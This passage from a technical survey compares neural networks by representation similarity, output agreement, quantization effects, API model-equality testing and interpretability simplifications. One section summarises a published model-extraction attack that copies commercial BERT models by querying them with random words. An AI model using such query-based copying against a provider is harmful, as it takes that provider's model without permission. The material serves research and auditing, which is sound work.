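which is 0.20 for 10 copies and 0.02 for 100. A linear map can turn either hidden layer into the other exactly, so linear regression would rate them as perfectly similar.

The main theorems in *Contravariance Theory* concern minimal networks, which have no redundant neurons. If two such networks solve a sufficiently hard task and their final representations match up to a linear map, then, except for a negligible set of weights, the neurons in earlier layers must also match one to one up to scaling. CKA corrected for scaling and duplication then gives a score of 1. These theorems suggest that harder tasks allow fewer different solutions. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish whether real networks are minimal and whether training avoids the exceptional weights.

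They also prove that when CKA is very close to 1, a rotation and uniform scaling can bring one representation close to the other. The guarantee is weak in the worst case, because the bound on the remaining error shrinks with the fourth root of 1 − CKA. Raising CKA from 0.99 to 0.9999 reduces the bound only about threefold.

A low similarity score may reflect irrelevant activity or a real difference in method. Qian and Pehlevan faced this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), where they trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to solve memory tasks in new ways. Penalising CKA with a reference network would not have worked, because the new network could have kept the old solution in a few directions and filled the others with irrelevant activity, which can drive CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

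Qian and Pehlevan penalised new networks for how well their activity predicted a reference network's. In a task that required remembering three bits, standard networks stored them as stable patterns of activity, while the new networks stored them in patterns that changed continually. Some of the new solutions did better than the standard ones under difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

### Do similar outputs imply similar representations?

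Many classifiers and language models score each label by taking the dot product of the input's representation and the label's vector, then convert the scores into probabilities. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map, provided that the representations and label vectors vary in every available direction.

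The guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only nearly the same. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their representations. Their construction places the inputs of each class in a cluster and rearranges the clusters in the second model, so that different classes become neighbours. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more confident. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the average correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001 or less.

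KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it gives little weight to improbable labels. Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of about 0.9999 for a photograph. The first gives "dog" 0.0001 and "spaceship" 0.00000001, while the second swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence is only 0.0009, even though the first model represents the cat as closer to dogs and the second as closer to spaceships.

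Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, so that improbable labels also count. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, a measure of their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε. With two dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25.

They also trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one pair, trucks lay between cars and ships in the first network and between cars and horses in the second. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the average correlation between the representations was only 0.55. Similar performance therefore does not require similar representations. The networks' outputs differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this pair does not show whether networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations. Their distance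 on the new measure was about 1.55, far too large for the bound to apply.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call two representations similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. They call them functionally similar for a task if the same holds for information about the correct answer. The input determines the answer, so representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The converse is false, because two networks can keep the same information about the answer and discard different irrelevant details.

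Model stitching is a practical test of functional similarity. A researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer, called the stitcher. If the combined network is as accurate as the second network was on its own, the first network's representation contains what the later layers need. Almudévar and Ortega show that the test has to succeed in both directions, because a network's own layers can turn an early representation into a later one, but no stitcher can restore information that those layers have discarded.

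Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. When two representations could reconstruct each other almost perfectly, stitching them almost always succeeded, but many pairs with low reconstruction scores could also be stitched. CKA followed the reconstruction score closely (R² = 0.94) when they allowed only approximate rotations and uniform scaling, though they checked this only for fully connected networks.

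The earlier examples of low CKA with identical outputs fit this account, since networks don't need similar representations to produce the same outputs. In the examples with rescaled or duplicated neurons, each representation contains all the information in the other. CKA is still low because it ignores only rotation and uniform scaling, and these representations differ by other linear maps. Whether two representations count as similar therefore depends on which transformations the researcher chooses to ignore.

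Two models can have high CKA and behave differently without contradicting the claim that representational similarity is sufficient for similar behaviour. That claim applies only when each representation can reconstruct the other, and a CKA of 0.95 or even 0.999 does not ensure this. A low-variance direction can hold the information that determines the answer, as in the BERT experiment.

The guarantee also covers only what a suitable output layer could compute, so the two networks' existing output layers may still disagree. For example, two networks with identical hidden layers would disagree on every cat and dog if one had those two labels swapped. The guarantee applies only to the inputs on which the researcher establishes it, so networks whose hidden layers reconstruct each other perfectly on noise could still fail to do so on photographs.

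### What calibration against chance changes

Measurement problems can also create a trend where there is none. Gröger and colleagues calibrated similarity scores to re-examine the claim that more capable models converge on a shared representation. They shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, recalculated the score, and repeated this many times. The score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed is the threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1,

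calibrated score = max[(observed score − τ)/(1 − τ), 0].

A raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

Calibration removes the finite-sample bias that raises CKA for wide layers, and it can also correct for choosing the best of many comparisons. Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more layer pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the data, rerun the whole search each time, and calibrate the original highest score against the highest scores from the shuffled data.

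They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the layers are. Much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry therefore came from the size of the models. The overlap in neighbours was real on this dataset, but Koepke and colleagues found that it shrinks in much larger collections.

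Even a calibrated score can miss a difference in the few directions that determine the networks' answers.

### Uses for representational measures

Representational measures are still useful for questions about representations. They are good at matching corresponding layers of two networks and detecting large changes between layers. They can also compare models whose outputs have nothing in common, such as a vision model and a language model. If two networks give the same answers but get a low similarity score, a researcher who has ruled out outliers, rescaling and duplicated neurons can look for differences in how the networks reach those answers, as in Qian and Pehlevan's memory tasks.

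Davari and colleagues recommend using several similarity measures, but the measures should have different weaknesses. CKA and representational similarity analysis are both affected by rescaled and duplicated neurons, so a result from one only weakly confirms a result from the other. Linear regression and stitching can undo both changes. Comparing two classifiers' outputs on natural inputs is a more direct way than any of these measures to predict whether they will give the same answers.

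## Do language models that agree on artificial prompts agree on real ones?

Language models that agree on real questions often disagree on random strings of words. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) trained five copies of BERT on SQuAD, a reading test in which every answer is a phrase from a given paragraph. The copies differed only in their random seed. The table shows how well their answers matched in F1, which scores the word overlap between two answers from 0 to 100.

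| Questions | Average agreement between two copies (F1) |
|---|---|
| SQuAD questions from the training set | 96.9 |
| New SQuAD questions | 90.4 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs with nonsense questions | 53.0 |
| Random words with nonsense questions | 41.2 |

The random questions had a little structure. Krishna and colleagues drew each paragraph's words according to their frequency in Wikipedia. To make a question, they picked words from the paragraph and added an opening such as "what" and a question mark at the end.

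All five copies gave the same answer to some random questions, but for reasons that people mostly could not follow. Human readers who saw 20 of these questions gave the models' answer 22% of the time, while on real SQuAD questions they matched the official answer 77% of the time.

### Copying a model with random words

Krishna and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a customer could copy a commercial model by sending it nonsense. For each task, they sent random queries to a fine-tuned BERT, the original, using as many queries as it had training examples. They then fine-tuned the public version of BERT on the original's answers. All the results in the table are for real test questions.

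| Task | Original | Copy made with random words | Copy made with Wikipedia text | Agreement of random-word copy with original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| SQuAD | 90.6 F1 | 79.1 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 78.1 F1 |
| Yes/no questions about a paragraph | 76.1% | training failed | 66.8% | – |

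Random words worked best for film reviews, probably because single words such as "dull" reveal much of a reviewer's opinion. They failed on yes/no questions, where always giving the more common answer already scores 62.1%. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a yes or no carries too little information about such a complex task, or that the original model was too inaccurate to copy. Using ten times as many queries raised the copy's score on SQuAD to 85.8 F1, but the film-review copy stayed at 90.1%.

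The SQuAD copy was trained only on random questions, but it agreed with the original more on real questions (78.1 F1) than on new random ones (50.5 F1). A copy can therefore learn much of a task without closely matching the original on the probes. A likely reason is that real questions usually have one phrase that fits far better than any other, so small differences between models don't change the answer. A random question may have several phrases that fit about equally badly.

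Pretraining gave the models much of the language ability that they could not learn from random words. QANet, a network without BERT's pretraining, reached 79.5 F1 when it learned from BERT's answers to real SQuAD questions, but only 55.9 with random ones. A model did not need to start from the same initial weights as BERT, since XLNet, a different pretrained model, reached 80.9 F1 with random questions.

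The design of the queries also mattered. In the sentence-pair task, a copy trained on pairs of independently drawn sentences reached 54.6% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 78.1% when the second sentence repeated the first with three words replaced. Independently drawn sentences share few words, and the original model almost always labelled such pairs "neutral" or "contradiction", so the copy saw few examples of "entailment".

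This imbalance was extreme for a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. The original model marked 97.2% of random questions as unanswerable, much as Nayak and colleagues' teacher model gave nearly all noise images the same label. The copy that Krishna and colleagues trained on these random questions scored 26.6 F1 on real answerable questions, while the original scored 82.1.

### Same average score, different answers

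The goal of compression is a smaller model that behaves like the original. One common method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Developers usually check the result by comparing the two models' average accuracy on standard tests.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that comparing accuracy misses many changes in a model's answers. They tested six quantization methods on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original model's, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would add 20% to 40% to that total on multiple-choice tests.

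Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change to a four-choice answer is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. On exam questions, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model's margin averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly, so it mostly changes answers with small margins, which are often wrong already.

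For example, suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compressing it changes 5% of the right answers (30) and 15% of the wrong ones (60). If half of those 60 become correct, accuracy is still 60%, even though 90 answers have changed.

Models with equal accuracy can differ much more than this. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, point out that two models with 60% accuracy could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. Their own measurements are harder to interpret. They report that 31.8% of decisions changed in one comparison, but this figure includes every question that both models got wrong.

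The share of changed answers also depends on the test. With one 4-bit method, Dutta and colleagues found that 3% to 6% of answers changed on questions about everyday physics, compared with 8% to 16% on exam questions. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems, 8-bit and 4-bit versions changed 12% to 30% of answers. An agreement rate measured on easy questions would therefore overstate agreement on hard ones.

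### Converting divergence into changed decisions

Reports on compressed models often give the KL divergence from the original model instead of counting changed answers. To test what that divergence implies, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 language models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. Felicio ran each pair on the same text and recorded how often their top choices for the next token differed.

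Total variation predicted these changes much more consistently than KL divergence. For next-token probabilities p and q, it is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|,

where the sum runs over all tokens v. The share of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95% of the copies. A copy with an average total variation of 0.05 therefore changes its top token at about 5% of positions.

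Two texts with the same average KL divergence can have very different numbers of changes in the top token. For small alterations, KL grows with the square of the change in a model's scores, while the chance of a new top token grows roughly in proportion to that change, and so to the square root of KL. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text one token in a hundred has a KL of 1 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, so by this rule the first text would have ten times as many changes.

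Felicio found this kind of concentration in GSM8K solutions, where most tokens are nearly certain. For a given model, the number of changed tokens divided by the square root of KL varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 between sets of text. When Felicio compared two copies across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had more changed tokens in 10.8% of cases, while the copy with the lower total variation had more in 1.3%. Within a single model and text, KL almost always ranked the copies correctly by number of changed tokens.

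Total variation makes results on different texts easier to compare, but someone still has to measure it on the text of interest. Felicio used encyclopedia text, exam questions, mathematics and computer code, so the results do not show whether the ratio stays near one on random tokens. On code, the ratio fell to about 0.91 for one new model.

Some token changes also matter more than others. Felicio describes two pruned copies of a Gemma model with the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8.

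### Compressing a model with random tokens

Many compression methods run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to see which weights matter. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) compared three kinds of calibration data: ordinary web text, tokens drawn uniformly from the model's vocabulary, and text the model generated itself. Each calibration set contained 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table gives average accuracy across the paper's tests for Mistral 7B, which scored 67.4% before compression.

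| Method | Web text | Random tokens | Model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (4-bit quantization) | 67.1% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| GPTQ (4-bit quantization) | 66.8% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| SparseGPT (removes half the weights) | 57.3% | 53.0% | 56.8% |
| Wanda (removes half the weights) | 53.7% | 48.4% | 53.5% |

Across the five models tested, replacing web text with random tokens reduced performance by at most about one point in quantization but by 2 to 7.5 points in pruning. Quantization keeps every weight at lower precision, so a poor estimate of which weights matter does limited damage, but pruning deletes the weights that seem least important.

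The pruning method Wanda, for example, scores a weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activations it receives. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and receives activations of about 10 on ordinary text, while another is 0.5 and receives activations of about 1. Their scores are 1 and 0.5, so Wanda would delete the 0.5 weight first. But if the neuron feeding the 0.1 weight responds only to grammatical phrases, its activations might fall to 1 on random tokens. The 0.1 weight would then score 0.1, and Wanda would delete it first, even though it is the more useful weight on ordinary text.

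These are average accuracies, so they could hide changes in individual answers. Quantization with random tokens may change more answers than quantization with web text, even if the average stays the same. Williams and colleagues' accuracy table cannot rule this out.

Even ordinary calibration text can miss the cases that compression is most likely to change. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) notes that if a share ρ of examples lies near a boundary between answers, n random examples contain none of them with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 128 examples, that probability is 28% if one example in a hundred lies near a boundary, and 88% if one in a thousand does. The paper also bounds the difference between a model's average loss on calibration text and on the target text by the total variation between the two text distributions.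 For random tokens and ordinary prose, the total variation is close to its maximum of 1, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the difference in loss.

### Is a provider serving the model it names?

Many people use language models through a company's servers and see only the output. The company might save money by serving a compressed version or a different model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) test statistically whether samples from the company's model and a trusted copy come from the same distribution.

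Their test sends both models the same prompts several times and counts matching characters or tokens. For two completions of one prompt, the match score is the number of positions at which they are identical. The test then calculates

MMD = average match within P + average match within Q − 2 × average match between P and Q,

where P is the trusted model and Q is the provider's. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy.

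Suppose a prompt asks for one word, and the trusted model outputs "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the provider's model outputs "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. Two answers from the trusted model match with probability 0.5, two from the provider's model with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32. It would be zero if the two models had the same probabilities. To find out whether an observed MMD could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the completions between the two groups and recalculate it.

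Gao and colleagues set the test's false alarm rate at 5%. With 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, its median power to detect quantization or watermarking (a hidden statistical mark in the output) was 77.4%. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test still always detected a switch to a different model, except between some members of the Llama family.

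Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 failed. The result depended on the prompts. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B passed with Wikipedia and code prompts but failed with chat prompts. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B failed only with code, and Fireworks' version failed with code and chat but passed with Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues suggest that code and chat rely more on knowledge that quantization disturbs. But the code and chat completions could also be five times as long as the Wikipedia ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompts.

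A failed test does not show how much worse the service is. On code problems, MMD explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. Harmless software differences can also affect the result. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large MMD values between copies of the same model, even when one came from a reputable provider. It also found that the test had much lower power than Gao and colleagues reported, below 20% for quantized versions of smaller models and often close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce.

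Later tests use more information or allow for harmless differences. The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) takes one completion per prompt from the provider and, according to *DiFR* (2025), typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It scores each completion by how highly the trusted model ranked its tokens, then finds where the provider's score falls among the trusted copy's scores. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely. The method needs the trusted model's weights, and its developers have not tested it against a provider that knows how it works and sends suspicious prompts to the genuine model. The test in *API-TAIL* (2026) passed all 26 honest services in its trial. With a few hundred queries, it could detect a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests.

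### Why requests for random output identify models

Artificial prompts can distinguish models very well. IRIS, introduced in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), prompts a model to flip a coin, pick a number or write a random sequence of digits. According to *Forty Questions* (2026), IRIS identified the correct service out of 17 96.5% of the time with eight queries, and the correct model out of 45 90% of the time with 16. A general text classifier could not identify providers from ordinary prose.

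Language models are poor sources of randomness, and each has its own biases. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes using these biases to identify a model from single-token answers. *FLIPS* (2026) asks models for random sequences built from two tokens and attributes its success to biases in these sequences that vary from model to model. To produce a good random sequence, a model must give the two tokens nearly equal probabilities, and then even a small difference between models visibly changes how often each token appears.

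The same difference between two language models can be easy to detect when they simulate coin flips and have practically no effect when they answer a factual question. Suppose the second model's odds for one answer over another are 1.5 times the first's. If the first model outputs "heads" 50% of the time, the second outputs it 60% of the time, which a few hundred flips would reveal. But if the first gives "Paris" a probability of 99.99% as the capital of France, the second gives it 99.993%, a difference too small to notice in use.

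Disagreement on these prompts is therefore strong evidence that two services differ somewhere, but weak evidence that they differ on useful tasks. IRIS flagged 78% of switches to another base model and only 8% of small changes in temperature, which controls how random the output is. But *Forty Questions* reports that IRIS could also distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model.

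### Fine-tuning can show on unrelated text

Gao and colleagues found that training on one kind of text can change a model's output on another. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, then tested it with Wikipedia prompts. The test detected the change more than half the time, even after a single pass through the code.

A model's activations can reveal what the new training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes. Some had learned false facts about a subject such as baking, some gave bad medical or financial advice, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions, they calculated

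δ = average of (fine-tuned activations − original activations)

in the middle layer. Averaging mostly cancels differences that vary from text to text and leaves any shift that is common to all of them.

They then translated this shift into words by inserting it into a model's activations and recording which tokens became likely. Between 20% and 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. The cat model's top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added a larger multiple of the shift during the fine-tuned model's generation, its output came to resemble the fine-tuning text.

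An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results identified it in only 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the results earned one of the top two grades out of five for only 30% of the models.

Unrelated text works here because part of the change is nearly the same for every input. All the fine-tuning examples shared a theme, so a constant shift towards that theme helped the model predict them. When Minder and colleagues removed the shift, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of the three models tested this way got better at predicting ordinary web text.

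More varied training leaves much less of a trace. When the researchers mixed in as much ordinary web text as fine-tuning text, their agents no longer identified the purpose reliably. General training for conversation left little or nothing to detect. The probes were real web pages, not random tokens. A constant shift would appear on random tokens too, but results from web pages can't show that the shift is constant on such different input.

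### Simplified models that match only on familiar text

Researchers often try to understand how a model works by simplifying part of it and studying the simpler version. They usually check that the two versions agree on familiar inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that agreement holds on new ones.

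Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. Each model had to predict which bracket closes next. Its second attention layer compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier position, and takes information mainly from the positions that match best. They simplified these vectors by keeping only the few directions in which the vectors varied most on training sequences.

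With four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket sequences that had appeared in training. On new sequences, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The main directions encoded coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. That was often enough for familiar sequences, but new ones required finer distinctions between depths.

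A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another test, Friedman and colleagues made each position take information only from its best match. This version agreed with the original on new arrangements but did better on sequences with deeper nesting than in training, so a researcher relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

The directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones that matter most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. With only the two highest-variance directions, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

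The same concern applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's activations into more interpretable parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It is trained on activations from a particular body of text, with a loss that penalises using many entries. Suppose omitting a direction adds 1 to the squared error whenever that direction is active. If it is active on one training token in 100,000, omitting it raises the average error by 0.00001. On specialised text where it is active on one token in ten, the same omission adds 0.1. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a model's activations well on its training text but omit a direction that is important on other text. This argument is based on how sparse autoencoders are trained, and Friedman and colleagues' experiments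 did not include them.

### Induction heads and repeated random tokens

Interpretability researchers use random tokens in one standard test for induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

To find such heads, a researcher draws, say, 50 random tokens and repeats the sequence. At each position in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the same token in the first copy, which is 49 positions back. The head's score is the average share of its attention that goes there:

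score = average over t = 51 to 100 of attention from position t to position t − 49.

A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the positions so far would score about 0.014.

Random tokens suit this purpose because they remove other clues. In ordinary text, a model might predict the second half of a repeated name from grammar, subject matter or general knowledge. None of these helps with a random sequence, so the model can only predict the second copy accurately by using the first. Accidental repeats are also rare, occurring in only about 2% of random 50-token sequences when the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens.

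The score measures what a head does when exact repetition is the only useful clue, which may differ from its role in ordinary text. For example, a head that responds only to identical tokens and one that also treats "color" and "colour" as a match could both score close to 1 on repeated random tokens but behave differently on real documents. Removing a high-scoring head may also barely change the model if other heads do the same copying.

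Friedman and colleagues provide some evidence about such a head in real text. They trained transformers to predict the next character in Java programs, then simplified one attention head at a time by keeping only 16 of the 64 directions in its keys and queries. They measured how often the simplified model made the same prediction as the original when the original was correct. The two agreed well for most heads and most kinds of character. But for names that had already appeared in the program, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on languages absent from training. Further analysis suggested this was an induction head.

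The result confirms that this kind of copying matters in real programs, and that a simplified version can understate how well it carries over to new languages. It does not show how closely a head's score on random tokens predicts its importance. Testing that would require scoring every head on repeated random tokens, then disabling each in turn to see whether accuracy on repeated words in ordinary text falls most for the highest-scoring heads.

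## Which inputs should be used to compare two models?

Neuroscientists had to choose test inputs long before anyone compared artificial networks. To describe a neuron, they present images, record its responses and fit a model that predicts them. For decades the images were often white noise, in which every pixel flickers independently. Researchers then had to test whether a model fitted to a neuron's responses to noise also predicted its responses to natural scenes.

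### White noise and natural scenes in neuroscience

The usual model of retinal responses is the linear-nonlinear (LN) model, which takes a weighted sum of recent pixel values, called a filter, and passes the result through a curve that converts it to a firing rate. In *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes*, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) fitted LN models to the responses of salamander retinal output neurons to white noise and to photographs that jittered as images do during eye movements. The LN models predicted responses to natural scenes poorly, as Heitman and colleagues had found in the primate retina in 2016. A three-layer convolutional network did almost as well as the neurons' variability allowed. It also beat the LN models when both were trained on white noise and tested on natural scenes, although it had about 150,000 parameters and they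 had about 4,000.

Besides the problem with noise, the LN models were too simple for either kind of image, since they also captured only a small part of the responses to fine-grained white noise.

When a model is too simple, its best fit depends on the stimuli. Suppose a neuron's response is u·v², where u and v are the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, measured from their average. If the pixels are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the linear filter that fits best is

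u + 2ρv.

On white noise ρ is zero, so v appears to have no effect. If ρ is 0.95, as it might be in a photograph, v gets almost twice the weight of u. A second neuron whose response is u would have the same filter as the first on white noise. A researcher who compared only the filters would conclude the two neurons were alike.

*The statistics of how natural images drive the responses of neurons* reports a similar result for three model neurons, one linear and two that also rescale their responses. Their response distributions were practically the same on white noise but differed substantially on natural images.

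How much this matters for real neurons is less clear. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* also found that LN models fitted to noise predicted responses to movies less accurately than models fitted to movies, but the gap was small. Models fitted only to movies did not predict responses to noise accurately either.

*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) defends artificial stimuli as the best tools for working out how a neuron functions. Many features of a photograph vary together, so an experimenter can't easily tell which of them drives the response. Bars and gratings let the experimenter vary one feature at a time. Rust and Movshon list five mechanisms that older models of the visual cortex lacked, all discovered with artificial stimuli. They argue that these omissions may explain why the older models fail on natural scenes.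 *A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005), in the same journal issue, makes the case for natural stimuli.

Rust and Movshon defend artificial stimuli as a way to discover mechanisms, but even they hold that the final test of a model is whether it predicts responses to natural scenes. Someone who wants to know whether two networks will give the same answers on real tasks needs only that final test.

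### Samples from the intended task

The most direct approach is to run both models on inputs from the intended task. The agreement rate then estimates how often the models agree on that task, so no density-ratio bound is necessary.

Suppose a hospital wants to replace a classifier with a compressed copy, and will accept different answers on at most 1% of scans. Because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05, 299 random scans without a disagreement are enough to certify the copy with 95% confidence. With one disagreement, the hospital needs 473 scans in total, and with two it needs 628. These numbers don't depend on the size of the images or the networks, and nobody has to label the scans.

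Even a good copy, with a true disagreement rate of 0.5%, has only a 22% chance of passing the smallest test, which allows no disagreements in 299 scans. With 2,000 scans, the hospital can allow up to 12 disagreements at the same confidence, and such a copy passes about 79% of the time. The scans also have to be independent, because a few hundred images from three patients provide little more evidence than three scans.

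Rare subgroups need their own samples, because a 1% limit on disagreement across all scans allows the models to disagree on every scan from a group that makes up 1% of the total. If one scan in 100 comes from a child, a random sample of 299 scans will include about three from children and has a 5% chance of including none. To certify the 1% limit for children, the hospital would need 299 children's scans. It could select them directly or draw about 30,000 scans at random.

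Checking many groups requires a larger sample from each. If 20 groups each had a disagreement rate just over 1% and were tested at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one would be about 64%. Raising the confidence for each group to 99.75% keeps that chance below 5%, but requires 597 scans per group without a disagreement. To estimate the overall rate from these samples, the hospital must weight each group by its share of real scans.

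### Inputs matched in mean and covariance

Photographs differ from white noise in many ways. To find out which differences matter, a researcher can give the noise some properties of photographs and leave out the rest.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). For each class in CIFAR-10, they calculated the mean and covariance of the pixels, then drew artificial images from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. These images have the right average colours and the right correlation between any two pixels, but are otherwise as random as possible. They looked nothing like aeroplanes, cats or ships, although a similar method applied to MNIST produced clearly recognisable digits.

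Belrose and colleagues trained networks on real photographs and tested them on the matched images throughout training. Early on, the networks classified many matched images correctly, so much of what they had learned required only means and covariances. Later, accuracy on matched images fell, often below the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers also edited photographs of one class to have the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited photographs to the new class.

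*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity (2022)* trained networks on increasingly close approximations to CIFAR-10 and tested them on the real photographs. Early in training, these networks did about as well as networks trained on the photographs themselves.

If two models agree on matched images but not on photographs, the cause is probably structure that means and covariances leave out, such as edges and shapes. Agreement on photographs but not on matched images is harder to interpret. Suppose three pixels in natural data each equal −1 or 1, the first two are independent, and the third is always the product of the first two. Every pixel averages zero and no two are correlated, so the matched inputs have three independent pixels. One classifier outputs the sign of the third pixel, and another outputs the sign of the product of the first two. They agree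 on every natural input but on only half of the matched ones.

Recordings from monkeys show how matched noise can hide a difference between two visual areas. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* describes artificial textures that share many statistics with natural ones, and noise images with the same mix of orientations and of coarse and fine detail. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond equally strongly to both on average, while neurons in V2, the next area, respond more strongly to the textures.

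For text, the frequencies of single tokens and of token pairs correspond to means and covariances. Krishna and colleagues made random paragraphs by drawing words according to their frequency in Wikipedia, which matches only the single-word frequencies. Drawing each token according to the one before it matches the pair frequencies as well. Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia language models on both kinds of text. The models' prediction error fell early in training, rose, and then fell again. The second fall probably occurred because the models had learned to infer the frequencies from earlier tokens in the same sequence. Two language models may therefore differ more at the end of a long artificial sequence than at its start, so researchers should report the sequence length when they compare models.

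Matched inputs can't replace missing task data, because estimating the covariance takes many real examples. The covariance matrix for 64-by-64-pixel colour images has about 150 million entries. Matched inputs are more useful for explaining a difference already found with task samples.

### Inputs optimised for disagreement

Accurate models must agree on most ordinary test images, so a random sample may contain few examples of how they differ. One remedy is to search existing photographs for likely disagreements. The tool in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* could help, since it predicts where models' representations will disagree.

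A more powerful method is to create the inputs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, search for images that two classifiers label differently with high confidence. In its simplest form, their score for an image x is

score(x) = min{p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x)},

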